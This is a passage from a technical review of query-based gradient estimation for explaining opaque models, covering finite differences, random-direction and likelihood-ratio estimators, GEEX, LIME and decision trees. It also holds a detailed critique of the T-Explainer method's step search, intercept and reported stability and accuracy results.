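where the last term in each line may have either sign. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels f(x) and the second-derivative term. This leaves 2·f′(x)·h plus an error of at most M·h³/3, and dividing by 2h gives f′(x) with an error of at most M·h²/6. If each reported score can also be wrong by up to ε, their difference can be wrong by 2ε, which adds ε/h to the slope's error. The worst-case total is

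E(h) = ε/h + M·h²/6.

Its derivative, −ε/h² + M·h/3, is zero at h = (3ε/M)^(1/3), where the error bound equals ½·M·h².

For the interface that rounds to four decimals, ε = 0.00005. If M = 1, the best step is about 0.053 and the worst-case error is about 0.0014. A step of 0.001 would raise the worst-case error to 0.05, and a step of 0.5 would raise it to about 0.04.

*A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (Berahas, Cao and colleagues, 2019) derives the same step, and the same bound multiplied by √d to cover the whole gradient. The paper's opening summary instead gives the step as (6ε/M)^(1/3), which makes the two error terms equal but does not minimise their sum. The resulting sum is only slightly larger (0.0015 instead of 0.0014 here).

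The error of a forward difference is at most L·h/2 + 2ε/h, where L bounds the second derivative. With L = 1 and the same rounding, the best step and the resulting error bound are both about 0.014. Centred differences are ten times as accurate in this case and need slightly less than twice as many queries, so they are usually worth the extra queries for a model with few features.

Analysts rarely know M for a hidden model, but the error grows slowly near the best step. Misjudging M by a factor of eight only doubles or halves the step, which keeps the error in the example below 0.0024. M also depends on the feature's units, so a step of 0.053 may be sensible for standardised income but useless for income in euros. T-Explainer, described in the next section, searches for a suitable step automatically.

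Rounding is a particular problem for the log-odds, which otherwise seem the best score to explain. Calculating them from a reported probability p divides the rounding error by roughly p(1 − p). At p = 0.99, the error grows about a hundredfold, to 0.005. If M is still 1, the best step becomes about 0.25 and the worst-case error about 0.03. Above 0.99995, the interface reports a probability of 1.0000, and the log-odds calculated from it are infinite.

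### Random directions

Another approach changes all the features at once. The analyst draws q random directions u₁, …, u_q, each a list of d numbers with length 1, and takes a step of size μ along each. The slope along a direction, multiplied by that direction, gives a crude estimate of the gradient. Averaging these estimates gives

ĝ = (d/q) · Σⱼ [f(x + μ·uⱼ) − f(x)]/μ · uⱼ.

The factor d is there because the square of any one entry of a random unit direction averages 1/d.

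Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues (2019), in *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data*, print a version of this formula that divides by μ twice, once inside the sum and once in front of it. Berahas and colleagues divide once, as do Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning*. (The version for several directions in the primer has a different slip, because it omits the division by the number of directions.)

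The function f(x) = 3x gives a quick check. With one feature, the only directions are +1 and −1, and the formula above returns 3 for both. With μ = 0.01, the version that divides by μ twice returns 300. This mistake inflates every slope by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking of features, but comparing the sum of the contributions with the actual gap would reveal it.

Using more directions reduces the random error, but the estimate converges to the gradient of a smoothed model rather than exactly to the gradient of f. The smoothed model's score at x is the average of f over a ball of radius μ around x. Liu and colleagues show that with one feature, this gradient is the centred difference with step μ.

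The main drawback is random error, which remains even when μ is tiny. For a linear model without rounding, and directions drawn from a normal distribution, Berahas and colleagues calculate a mean squared error of (d + 1)/q times the squared length of the gradient. An error of about 10% of the gradient's length therefore requires about 100·(d + 1) directions, whereas finite differences recover the gradient exactly in this case.

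| Estimator | Queries for 20 features | Queries for a 224 × 224 colour image | Typical error on a linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward differences | 21 | 150,529 | None |
| Centred differences | 40 | 301,056 | None |
| Random directions | About 2,100 | About 15 million | 10% |

Berahas and colleagues ran 10,000 trials on a linear function of 32 features. With 128 random directions, the error in the estimated gradient was less than half the gradient's length in only about half the trials. Forward differences would have found this gradient exactly with 33 queries. Berahas and colleagues conclude that random directions offer no theoretical or practical advantage for standard optimisation algorithms.

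The same seems true for attribution whenever the analyst can make d + 1 queries. With fewer queries, random directions still give a rough estimate that covers every feature. Choosing the directions well can help if only a few features matter. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) reports that directions aligned with the gradient gave much better estimates of the important slopes when the gradient was extremely sparse. But the advantage in its experiments was consistent only when the gradient was known exactly, and an analyst querying a hidden model does not know it.

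### The likelihood-ratio method

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*, estimate gradients for image models by adding random noise to every pixel. They make n noisy copies of the image, multiply each copy's score by its noise, and average. For normally distributed noise zⱼ with standard deviation σ, the estimate is

ĝ = 1/(n·σ²) · Σⱼ f(x + zⱼ) · zⱼ.

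If brightening a pixel raises the score, copies with positive noise at that pixel score higher on average, so the products average to a positive number. If the pixel has no effect, the positive and negative products cancel out. Zhang and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the average of the true gradient over the noisy copies. Like the estimate from random directions, it therefore describes a smoothed model.

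The formula never subtracts the original score f(x), which makes it very noisy. According to their own approximation for small noise, the variance that one copy contributes to the estimate for pixel i is

f(x)²/σ² + 2·gᵢ² + Σₖ gₖ²,

where the sum runs over all the other pixels. The first term has nothing to do with the slopes. For a score of 0.9 and σ = 0.1, it equals 81. *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) similarly warns that estimators with one query per direction have a variance that can grow with d² and explodes as the perturbation shrinks. Subtracting f(x) from each score removes this problem, as Berahas and colleagues point out, and costs only one extra query in total.

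Zhang and colleagues instead reduce the variance by adding noise to one randomly placed rectangular block at a time, so that each pixel's estimate picks up less noise from the other pixels. Their proof that this reduces the variance compares it with adding noise to the whole image, where each pixel receives noise in the same number of copies under both methods. If each pixel has a 10% chance of falling inside the block, the block method needs ten times as many queries to meet that condition.

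They measured accuracy by the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients, which is 100% when they point in the same direction and 0% when they are perpendicular. Without blocks, the similarity was 7.8% with 1,000 copies and 20.5% with 100,000. Blocks a tenth of the image's size raised it to 38.5%, which is still an angle of about 67 degrees between the gradients.

Heatmaps made from these inaccurate gradients still did well in a deletion and insertion test. The test deletes pixels in order of importance and records the class probability, so a lower score is better. It also inserts pixels into a blank image in the same order, and for this part a higher score is better. The test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, four networks and four ways of turning gradients into heatmaps. The method was set to 1,000 copies, compared with 8,000 for RISE, which covers random parts of the image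 and records how the model's score changes.

| Heatmap for ResNet-18 | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 13.3 | 60.3 |
| Plain gradient, true | 15.7 | 58.2 |
| Plain gradient, estimated | 15.4 | 58.7 |
| Integrated gradients, true | 11.9 | 62.2 |
| Integrated gradients, estimated | 10.3 | 64.8 |

Estimated gradients outperformed true gradients on both scores in all sixteen combinations of network and heatmap method. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the smoothing effect of the noise. That is plausible, but it means the results support using smoothed gradients as explanations and don't show that the estimates are accurate.

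The comparison with RISE is also less favourable than it looks. On ResNet-18, the plain estimated gradient did worse than RISE. The version that beat RISE by the widest margin used integrated gradients, which here averaged the gradient at 50 points along a path. If each point needed its own 1,000 copies, this would take 50,000 queries.

The paper also applies the method to GPT-Vision, a model that answers questions about images in text. Text has no gradient, so the researchers had to construct a numerical score. For open questions, they used another model to measure how similar the answer was to a target text. The resulting heatmap explains that similarity, which depends on both models.

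### GEEX

Cai and Wunder (2024), in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, combine this kind of estimate with a baseline. They point out that an estimated gradient, like a true one, is misleading where the model has saturated. Their method, GEEX, therefore averages estimates along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

1. Pick a random point on the line.
2. Add random noise to it and query the model once.
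3. Multiply the score by the noise and divide by σ².
4. Repeat, average the results, and multiply each feature's average by its difference from the baseline.

GEEX averages rough gradient estimates from points along the line. Nearby points usually have similar gradients, so the errors in their estimates partly cancel. GEEX also pairs each noise pattern with its negative, which reduces the variance much as a centred difference does. For large photographs, it blurs the noise so that neighbouring pixels change together. Cai and Wunder acknowledge that this violates the assumption of independent noise and sacrifices some correctness for usefulness.

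They tested GEEX with 5,000 queries per image on handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and ImageNet photographs. The scores below measure how far the model's confidence fell as they replaced the most important pixels with baseline values. Higher scores are better.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients (true gradients) | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.881 |
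| GEEX | 0.947 | 0.935 | 0.795 |
| RISE | 0.910 | 0.893 | 0.766 |
| LIME | 0.865 | 0.817 | 0.693 |
| Estimated gradient at the input | 0.883 | 0.838 | 0.381 |
| Random order | 0.309 | 0.357 | 0.400 |

GEEX scored highest among the methods that only query the model, and on the two sets of small images it slightly beat integrated gradients. On ImageNet it fell well behind integrated gradients, which is unsurprising with only 5,000 queries for 268,203 input values. The estimated gradient at the input did worse than deleting pixels at random. The deletion test replaces pixels with a baseline, so it may favour methods that measure contributions from that same baseline. With random replacement values instead, GEEX still led the query-only methods on ImageNet, but only narrowly beat LIME, by 0.906 to 0.884.

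The test does not compare GEEX with an obvious alternative, centred differences. These take two queries per pixel, or 1,568 at each point for a 784-pixel MNIST image. With 5,000 queries, an analyst could compute them at three points along the path, and it is not clear that GEEX would do better.

Cai and Wunder also present a proof that their estimate converges to the true gradient, which would make GEEX complete, but the estimate does not generally converge to the true gradient when the amount of noise is fixed. For example, f(x) = x³ − x has a slope of −1 at zero, but with noise of standard deviation σ, the estimate converges to 3σ² − 1, which is +2 when σ = 1. The function has the same score at a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, but the GEEX contribution converges to 3σ², or 3 when σ = 1. GEEX is complete for the smoothed model, whose scores at the baseline and the input may differ from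 the real model's. The noise in their tests was not small, with σ = 1.0 for the small images and 0.3 for ImageNet.

### What LIME's slopes measure

LIME, a widely used explanation method, queries the model on altered copies of the input and fits a simple model, usually linear, to the outputs. The coefficients of the linear model serve as the explanation. The method is not formulated in terms of gradients.

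Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, show how these coefficients relate to the gradient. They study C-LIME, a simplified version for continuous features, which draws copies a from a normal distribution around x and fits an ordinary least-squares line. With unlimited copies, its coefficient for feature i is

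cov(f(a), aᵢ)/σ²,

the covariance between the score and the feature divided by the variance of the noise. This is also the expected result of SmoothGrad, which averages true gradients over noisy copies. The likelihood-ratio estimate converges to the same number, because multiplying scores by noise and averaging is a way of calculating a covariance.

The methods need different numbers of samples to converge. Least squares accounts for the particular noise in the sample, so it recovers a linear model exactly from d + 1 suitable queries, while the likelihood-ratio estimate is still very noisy after the same number. SmoothGrad gets d numbers from each back-propagated gradient, compared with one from each query. Agarwal and colleagues prove bounds in which the number of samples grows with log d for SmoothGrad and with d log d for C-LIME.

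Agarwal and colleagues tested the result on small neural networks for three datasets: simulated points with two features, 10,503 Polish companies at risk of bankruptcy (15 features), and 12,330 online shopping sessions (11 features). The two methods agreed closely after about 100 copies, far fewer than the theory required. These were small problems, and they dropped the categorical features because the theory does not cover them. The methods also agreed on a smoothed gradient, and with σ = 1 on standardised features, the noise was as large as the typical spread of the data.

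LIME's standard version for tabular data first sorts each feature's values into bins. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) finds that the resulting coefficients are still roughly proportional to the partial derivatives, but advises against relying heavily on their exact values. Multiplying them by differences from a baseline would therefore not give reliable contributions.

The estimate also depends on the width of the neighbourhood. LIME gives more weight to copies near the input, and a setting called the bandwidth determines how quickly this weight falls with distance. According to *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), all the coefficients vanish when the bandwidth is very small, and some can change sign as it grows. A smoothed slope can also change sign with width, even without bins. For x³ − x at zero, the smoothed slope is −0.73 with σ = 0.3 and +2 with σ = 1.

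Agarwal and colleagues show that widening the neighbourhood, by increasing the noise σ, also makes explanations more stable. If the gradient's length never exceeds G, moving the input a small distance changes the expected explanation by at most G/(2σ) times that distance. With more noise, however, the explanations describe the model's behaviour over a larger area.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) extends this view to eight methods: LIME, C-LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, plain gradients, gradient × input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. It shows that they all approximate the model locally with a simple function and differ only in the neighbourhood they cover and how they measure the error. It also proves that no method can be best for every neighbourhood, and recommends choosing the one that best matches the model in the neighbourhood of interest. This is sensible, but the user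 has to decide which changes to the input matter. For a loan applicant, those might be the changes they could make within a year.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) points out that if the model could be any function, common local explanations give the user no information about it beyond the prediction itself. They become informative once the user can assume that the model is simple or robust in some way. The limit M in the step-size calculation is such an assumption, and queries cannot prove it because the model could behave differently between the queried points.

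### Decision trees

Decision trees break this assumption. A tree sorts inputs by a series of thresholds and gives every input in the same final group the same score, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and does not exist at the thresholds. Lenders often use combinations of many trees, so this problem arises in practice.

Suppose a tree gives a score of 0 if x is at most 0.5 and 1 otherwise, and the input is 0.52. The table shows the centred difference for several step sizes.

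| Step h | Score at 0.52 − h | Score at 0.52 + h | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |

None of these slopes gives the right contribution. With a baseline of 0, the contribution should be 1, but multiplying the four slopes by the input's distance from the baseline, 0.52, gives 0, 5.2, 2.6 and 1.3. A step of 0.26 would give 1, but only because it is half that distance. The forward difference is zero for every positive step because increasing x never crosses the threshold.

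Smoothing gives the tree a gradient everywhere, but its size depends almost entirely on the amount of noise. For normally distributed noise, the slope at 0.52 is about 0.03 with σ = 0.005, about 7.4 with σ = 0.05 and about 2.0 with σ = 0.2. A model that combines hundreds of trees has many small jumps instead of one large one, so a fairly wide step may capture a meaningful trend. The analyst should then report the step along with the slope.

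*Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) recommends replacing derivatives for such models with the change in the prediction over a step the user chooses. For the tree, raising x by 0.05 leaves the score exactly the same, and lowering it by 0.05 reduces the score by exactly 1. The method can also change several features at once, and it includes a measure of how far the model departs from a straight line over the step, to discourage users from extrapolating. *fmeffects* (2023) implements the method as an R package. The drawback is that these effects describe only a particular change and do not divide the prediction's gap from a baseline among the features.

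Dhurandhar and colleagues use estimated gradients on tree models, but only to guide a search for a small change to the input that would alter the predicted class. For one rejected loan application in a German dataset, the tree would have approved the loan if the applicant had more money in their checking account, a lower instalment rate and no dependants. A poor gradient estimate may make the search slower or less successful, but the method queries the model to check the class of the changed input it returns. A first-order attribution has no comparable check on each feature's contribution.

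### Queries that describe impossible inputs

Estimating a gradient often means querying the model on inputs that could not occur, commonly because features are correlated. Suppose a model uses an applicant's income (x1) and the tax they paid (x2), both standardised, and the two are equal for everyone in the training data. The models f = x1 and f = 5·x1 − 4·x2 then produce identical scores for each applicant in that data. Finite differences correctly return slopes of 1 and 0 for the first model and 5 and −4 for the second, but the models' scores differ only for applicants whose x1 and x2 are unequal, and the training data contains none.

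An analyst can draw perturbations in which correlated features move together. The theorem by Agarwal and colleagues still applies as long as no feature is an exact combination of the others, but separating the features takes more queries, or more precise scores, as the correlation grows. If income and tax always move together exactly, the analyst can estimate only the sum of their slopes, which is 1 in both models. Reporting one contribution for the pair is then more honest.

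Integer features need a whole-number step. The best step in the rounding example was about 0.053, but an interface may reject an input of 2.053 missed payments, or round it back to 2 and return a slope of zero. A step of one missed payment avoids both problems, but the result is a finite change and may be far from the derivative of the underlying formula.

For categorical features, a slope usually has no meaning. If a lender codes teachers as 1, nurses as 2 and drivers as 3, the estimated slope depends on this arbitrary order. Using a separate 0-or-1 column for each occupation removes the order, but a small step then describes someone who is 95% teacher and 5% nurse. Dhurandhar and colleagues note that only the observed values of a categorical feature have meaning, and they map each category to a number based on its frequency. This keeps the number of columns small, but an occupation's frequency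 may have little to do with its effect on the score. For attribution, it is simpler to replace the applicant's category with the baseline's and record the change in score, which takes one query per feature.

Noise can also push values outside their permitted range. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 moves a black pixel out of range about two-thirds of the time. An interface that accepts only valid images will clip these values, so the noise the model receives no longer matches the noise in the formula, and the estimate is biased. When a single feature is at its lower limit, such as a debt of zero, a forward difference avoids the problem because it only increases the value. Dhurandhar and colleagues optionally add a term to their search that favours inputs likely to occur in the data, but this requires an estimate of the data's distribution, which an outsider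 querying a lender's model may not have.

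## T-Explainer, a Taylor method for models that can only be queried

T-Explainer is an explanation tool based on centred differences. Ortigossa developed it in doctoral research at the University of São Paulo because the leading attribution methods can give different explanations for the same input each time they are run. T-Explainer uses no random sampling. It estimates the slope for each feature from queries to the model and reports these slopes as the features' importances.

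### Searching for the step

The developers write that they know of no closed formula for the best step. The formula in the previous section requires a bound on the third derivative, so T-Explainer instead runs a binary search:

1. Set a lower limit for the step, equal to the distance between the two closest points in the dataset, and an upper limit.
2. Take the step h halfway between the limits.
3. Estimate every slope by centred differences with this step.
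4. Raise all the features by h at once, query the model there, and subtract the change that the slopes predict. The result is a reconstruction of f(x).
5. If the squared difference between the reconstruction and the real f(x) exceeds a tolerance, make h the new upper limit. The tolerance is a constant C times the square of the current lower limit.
6. Otherwise, stop if the squared difference has changed by less than the tolerance since the last round. If it has changed by more, make h the new lower limit.
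7. Return to step 2, up to a maximum number of rounds.

In the running example, raising both features by h from (2, 1) gives a score of 14 + 13h + 3h². The slopes of 9 and 4 predict a change of 13h. Subtracting this from the new score gives a reconstruction of 14 + 3h², with a squared error of 9h⁴. With C = 1 and limits of 0.01 and 1, the search tries steps of about 0.505, 0.258, 0.134, 0.072, 0.041 and 0.056, then stops. This takes 31 queries if the software stores f(x) after the first round.

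But centred differences return exactly 9 and 4 at all of those steps, because the function is quadratic. The search measures the model's curvature over the step, whereas the error of a centred difference comes from the third derivative. The search can therefore reject steps that give accurate slopes. It can also accept steps that give inaccurate ones, because it checks the reconstruction in only one direction. For example, both true slopes of f(x1, x2) = x1³ − x2³ are zero at (0, 0). When both features increase by the same amount, the cubes cancel and the reconstruction is exact for any step. With the same settings as before, the search stops at a step of about 0.75 and returns slopes of about 0.57 and −0.57.

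To guard against misleading zeros, the algorithm also widens the search step if the matrix of slopes is singular. For a single score, the matrix is singular only when every slope is zero. For all the class probabilities together, the test cannot work as written when the model has at least as many features as classes. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their slopes for any feature add up to zero and the matrix never has full rank.

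Setting the lower limit requires finding the closest pair of applicants, so an outsider who can query a lender's model also needs representative data. If two applicants in that data are identical, the lower limit and the tolerance both start at zero, and any bend in the model makes the search keep halving the step until it runs out of rounds.

### Retraining a copy for categorical features

Categories usually enter a model as separate 0-or-1 columns, called one-hot columns. The developers worry that derivatives with respect to such columns will give zero importance to features that matter. Their remedy changes the model:

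1. The user identifies the one-hot columns.
2. The software adds a random displacement to each 0 and 1 in a copy of the training data. The developers used displacements of up to 0.1 in either direction.
3. It rescales the altered columns to the same range as the numerical features.
4. It trains a copy of the model further on the altered data.
5. T-Explainer computes the slopes of this copy.

The explanation therefore describes the copy. The developers report that small displacements did not significantly reduce the copy's accuracy, but similar accuracy does not imply similar slopes. For example, c, c² and 3c² − 2c³ all equal 0 at c = 0 and 1 at c = 1, so they agree on every valid value of a one-hot column, but their slopes at c = 1 are 1, 2 and 0.

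The added noise may work against its purpose. The software chooses the displacement at random, so a column value of 0.95 carries the same information about the outcome as 1.05. A copy that learned this perfectly would be flat around 0 and 1, where T-Explainer measures the slope. A real network will usually have some slope there because its output has to change between the two clusters, but the size of that slope depends more on how the network interpolates than on how much the category matters.

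Retraining also requires the weights and the training data, so T-Explainer is not a query-only method for models with categorical features. The simpler option from the previous section, swapping in the baseline's category, does not change the original model.

### The intercept and the error bound

T-Explainer presents its result in the additive form that SHAP uses, which is a constant plus one term for each feature. The constant, or intercept, is the model's average prediction f̄. For an input displaced from x by h, the explanation is

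g(x + h) = f̄ + ∇f(x)·h.

The developers derive the method from Taylor's theorem and state that the approximation's error is of second order, meaning at most a constant times ‖h‖², where ‖h‖ is the length of the displacement. This cannot be right in general. When h is zero, the bound is zero, so g(x) should equal f(x), but the formula gives the average prediction f̄. If a lender's model gives an applicant 580 points and the average score is 640, the error at h = 0 is 60 points. The bound can hold only at inputs that receive the average score.

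Using f(x) as the intercept restores the bound, provided the second derivatives are bounded nearby. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) writes the expansion this way, with f(x) as the constant and an explicit displacement from x to a baseline. At x itself, the corrected formula reduces to f(x) = f(x), which attributes nothing to the features. Explaining why the applicant scored 60 points below average requires choosing a baseline b with the average score and multiplying each slope by xᵢ − bᵢ. The error then grows with the square of the distance from x to b. The average applicant may not be a suitable baseline, because a non-linear model need not give that applicant the average score.

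### Are bare slopes contributions?

A linear model with one feature shows the difference. Suppose a model predicts the probability of repayment as 0.2 + 0.5·x1, where x1 runs from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5. The average prediction is 0.45. An applicant with x1 = 0.9 has a predicted probability of 0.65, but adding T-Explainer's importance of 0.5 to the average prediction gives 0.95. Multiplying the slope by 0.4, the applicant's difference from the average x1, gives a contribution of 0.2 and the correct total. An applicant with x1 = 0.1 also gets an importance of +0.5, although the low value puts the prediction 0.2 below the average.

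The sum of the slopes also depends on the units. In the running example, the slopes add up to 13, close to the score of 14. If someone records x1 in units half as large, so that 2 becomes 4, its slope falls to 4.5 and the sum falls to 8.5, although the model's scores are unchanged. Scaling all the features to run from 0 to 1 makes their slopes comparable. Each slope then estimates the effect of moving a feature across its whole observed range, which is a reasonable measure of sensitivity but not of how much the applicant's actual value contributes.

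*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proposes that a faithful attribution should leave only a small remainder and divide the Taylor terms reasonably among the features. *TaylorPODA* (Tang, Esnaola and Panoutsos, 2025), a later method for opaque models, also starts from whole Taylor terms. A slope is only the coefficient of a first-order term, so it must be multiplied by a displacement before it can be a share of the score.

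The developers also claim that T-Explainer is consistent. In SHAP's theory, this means that if a model changes so that adding a feature has a greater effect on the score, the feature's attribution must not fall. A counterexample is a model that changes from f(x) = 0.1·x to f(x) = min(x, 0.5), with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0. Adding the feature then raises the score by 0.5 instead of 0.1, but the slope at the input drops from 0.1 to 0, so the feature's attribution falls to 0.

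T-Explainer computes slopes without a baseline, one of the hidden choices that Sarpong and Commey describe as shaping attributions. It still depends on how the features are scaled, and it needs a reference if the importances are meant to add up. An analyst who wants contributions can multiply the slopes by the features' differences from a stated baseline, which takes only one more query, for the baseline's score.

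### Stability under small changes

Ortigossa and colleagues compared T-Explainer with SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients, gradient × input and DeepLIFT on two synthetic datasets of 1,000 cases each. The first has four features, two informative and two random. A covariance matrix must be symmetric, but the one printed for one of this dataset's classes is not, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess the intended matrix. The second dataset has 20 features and comes from OpenXAI, a toolkit for evaluating explanations. The models were neural networks with ReLU units and an ensemble of 500 decision trees.

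They also tested networks on four real datasets:

- Banknote Authentication has 1,372 genuine and forged notes, described by four features.
- German Credit has 1,000 applicants, with nine features after the developers simplified it.
- HELOC has 9,871 applications for home equity credit and 23 features.
- HIGGS has 98,050 simulated particle collisions and 28 features.

Their main stability measure, relative input stability (RIS), compares the explanation e of an input x with the explanation e′ of a slightly altered input x′. It divides the relative change in the explanation by the relative change in the input:

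RIS = ‖(e − e′)/e‖ / ‖(x − x′)/x‖,

where the divisions inside the bars apply feature by feature and a small threshold prevents division by zero. The developers report both the largest value among the altered inputs and the mean. A companion measure, relative output stability, divides by the relative change in the prediction instead. They also corrected an existing implementation that replaced negative importances with a small constant and so missed any instability in them.

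The table gives the mean RIS, where lower values are better. In the rows for tree ensembles, the SHAP column refers to TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for trees.

| Data and model | T-Explainer | SHAP | LIME | Integrated gradients | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 features, trees | 111.4 | 38.0 | 200.4 | – | – |
| 4 features, network | 5.97 | 38.59 | 127.1 | 19.33 | 9.75 |
| 20 features, trees | 28.95 | 37.83 | 143.6 | – | – |
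| 20 features, network | 26.2 | 7,272 | 125.6 | 28.35 | 63.36 |
| Banknotes, 3-layer network | 3.09 | 468 | 9.34 | 1.54 | 4.41 |
| German Credit, 3-layer network | 49.4 | 14,044 | 131.1 | 59.5 | 63.2 |
| HELOC, 3-layer network | 8.49 | 1,330 | 3.84 | 4.21 | 33.67 |
| HELOC, 5-layer network | 5.37 | 1,757 | 39.96 | 7.21 | 66.01 |
| HIGGS, 3-layer network | 45.0 | 5,213 | 90.0 | 49.7 | 79.9 |
| HIGGS, 5-layer network | 57.7 | 4,309 | 130.8 | 101.1 | 123.9 |

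T-Explainer was far more stable than SHAP on every network. TreeSHAP was clearly more stable than T-Explainer on the four-feature data, which the developers attribute to TreeSHAP's deterministic calculation and the small number of features. T-Explainer was often only slightly more stable than integrated gradients, and it was less stable on the banknote data and the smaller HELOC network. DeepLIFT's results were almost identical to those of gradient × input throughout, so it adds little as a separate comparison.

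T-Explainer's advantage over gradient × input comes partly from not multiplying by the input. Within one linear region of a ReLU network, a logit's gradient is constant, but gradient × input still changes whenever the input does. The attributions here explain the networks' probabilities, whose gradients do vary within a region, but multiplying by the input adds further variation.

RIS also treats all relative changes alike. An importance that rises from 0.0001 to 0.0003 counts as much as one that rises from 0.1 to 0.3. A method that correctly gives a random feature almost no importance can therefore look unstable because of changes that no user would notice.

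### Repeated runs

The developers also introduced run explanation stability (RES), the largest distance between any one explanation and the mean when the same unaltered input is explained several times. They based it on a similar measure in LEAF, a framework for evaluating local linear explanations that Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi presented in *To trust or not to trust an explanation* (2021). T-Explainer scored a perfect zero in every test. For the network with 20 features, LIME scored 0.03 and SHAP 0.2.

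A deterministic method gives the same result for the same input every time, so its RES is zero whether its answer is right or wrong. Integrated gradients and TreeSHAP also scored zero. A program that assigned an importance of 1 to every feature of every applicant would score zero on RES and perfectly on the other two stability measures. Fixing the seed of LIME's random number generator would make its runs identical without improving any of the explanations.

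Repeatability still matters to a rejected applicant, who would reasonably distrust a lender that gave different reasons each time. But it doesn't show which explanation to believe when methods conflict, as they often do. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Local accuracy

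To test completeness, the developers added up each explanation and counted how often the total came within a tolerance of the predicted probability. They call this measure local accuracy preservation. These are the results for the three-layer network, at tolerances of 0.1 and 0.05:

| Method | 4 features, 0.1 | 4 features, 0.05 | 20 features, 0.1 | 20 features, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Explainer | 55.7% | 49.0% | 49.4% | 31.1% |
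| SHAP | 43.2% | 41.9% | 28.1% | 22.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 47.7% | 44.5% | 16.6% | 12.2% |
| Gradient × input | 46.4% | 43.9% | 37.7% | 26.6% |
| LIME | 1.7% | 1.0% | 10.1% | 5.6% |

T-Explainer came first in every column, but on the easier dataset it missed by more than 0.1 in 44% of cases. A tolerance of 0.1 is wide for a probability, so this is a poor result for a property the developers say the method has.

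SHAP's figures are harder to accept. Exact Shapley values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction by construction, so they should pass in 100% of cases. The usual sampling method preserves this property even with few samples, because it adds the features one at a time in a random order, and the changes along any single order add up to the full difference.

A wrong intercept cannot explain the figures by itself either. It would shift every total by the same amount, so SHAP would pass in every case or in none. The error must vary from case to case. That could happen if the SHAP values explained a different score from the one in the test, such as the log-odds, or the probability of one fixed class when the test used the probability of the predicted class. It could also happen if a sampler estimated each feature separately, without making the estimates add up.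 Integrated gradients is also complete in theory, apart from small numerical errors, so its low figures suggest a problem with the test setup. Until someone finds the cause, the table is weak evidence that T-Explainer is more locally accurate than SHAP.

T-Explainer's own result is also puzzling. Where the network is confident, the slopes of its probability are close to zero, so the additive formula returns roughly the average prediction. On the balanced four-feature data, that average should be about 0.5, far from the network's probability, which is near 0 or 1.

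### Faithfulness

The faithfulness test keeps the k features that an explanation ranks highest, sets all the others to zero, and measures how close the new prediction is to the original. A score of 1 means that the prediction did not change. (Setting features to zero raises problems of its own, which a later section covers.)

When the test kept only one feature of the four-feature data, T-Explainer did best, scoring 0.734 against 0.606 for SHAP. With two features, SHAP rose to 0.840 and T-Explainer stayed at 0.734. The two-feature result is arguably more revealing, because this dataset has exactly two informative features. SHAP also led on the 20-feature data whenever the test kept three or more features.

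The larger real datasets gave mixed results:

| Data and network | Features kept | T-Explainer | SHAP | LIME | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC, 3 layers | 1 | 0.636 | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.638 |
| HELOC, 3 layers | 9 | 0.871 | 0.800 | 0.845 | 0.862 |
| HELOC, 5 layers | 1 | 0.703 | 0.637 | 0.663 | 0.676 |
| HELOC, 5 layers | 9 | 0.782 | 0.767 | 0.766 | 0.791 |
| HIGGS, 3 layers | 1 | 0.632 | 0.636 | 0.716 | 0.638 |
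| HIGGS, 3 layers | 9 | 0.641 | 0.596 | 0.683 | 0.607 |
| HIGGS, 5 layers | 1 | 0.609 | 0.566 | 0.677 | 0.644 |
| HIGGS, 5 layers | 9 | 0.636 | 0.629 | 0.651 | 0.592 |

LIME performed best on HIGGS at every number of features tested, although its explanations were less stable than T-Explainer's. On HELOC, the best method depended on the network and the number of features kept. Two of HELOC's features and five of German Credit's are categorical, so T-Explainer uses a retrained copy of the model for those datasets.

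### Limits and independent evidence

The developers acknowledge that T-Explainer does not yet fully support tree models, but they call its results on the 20-feature tree ensemble remarkable. Those results concern stability, and a method can be stable on trees without measuring anything meaningful. The one-threshold tree in the previous section jumps at 0.5. At an input of 0.52, every step that crosses the threshold leaves a reconstruction error of 0.5, while every shorter step gives a slope of zero and makes the search widen the step again. The search converges on a step of 0.02 and returns a slope of either zero or about 25, depending on the round in which it stops.

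They also found that finite differences became unstable near decision boundaries, where the predicted class changes, and they attribute this to discontinuities. That explanation fits trees and models that output only a label, but a neural network's probability does not jump at the boundary, even if it may be steep there. The instability is a problem in credit scoring, since applicants just below the cut-off have the most reason to ask what made the difference.

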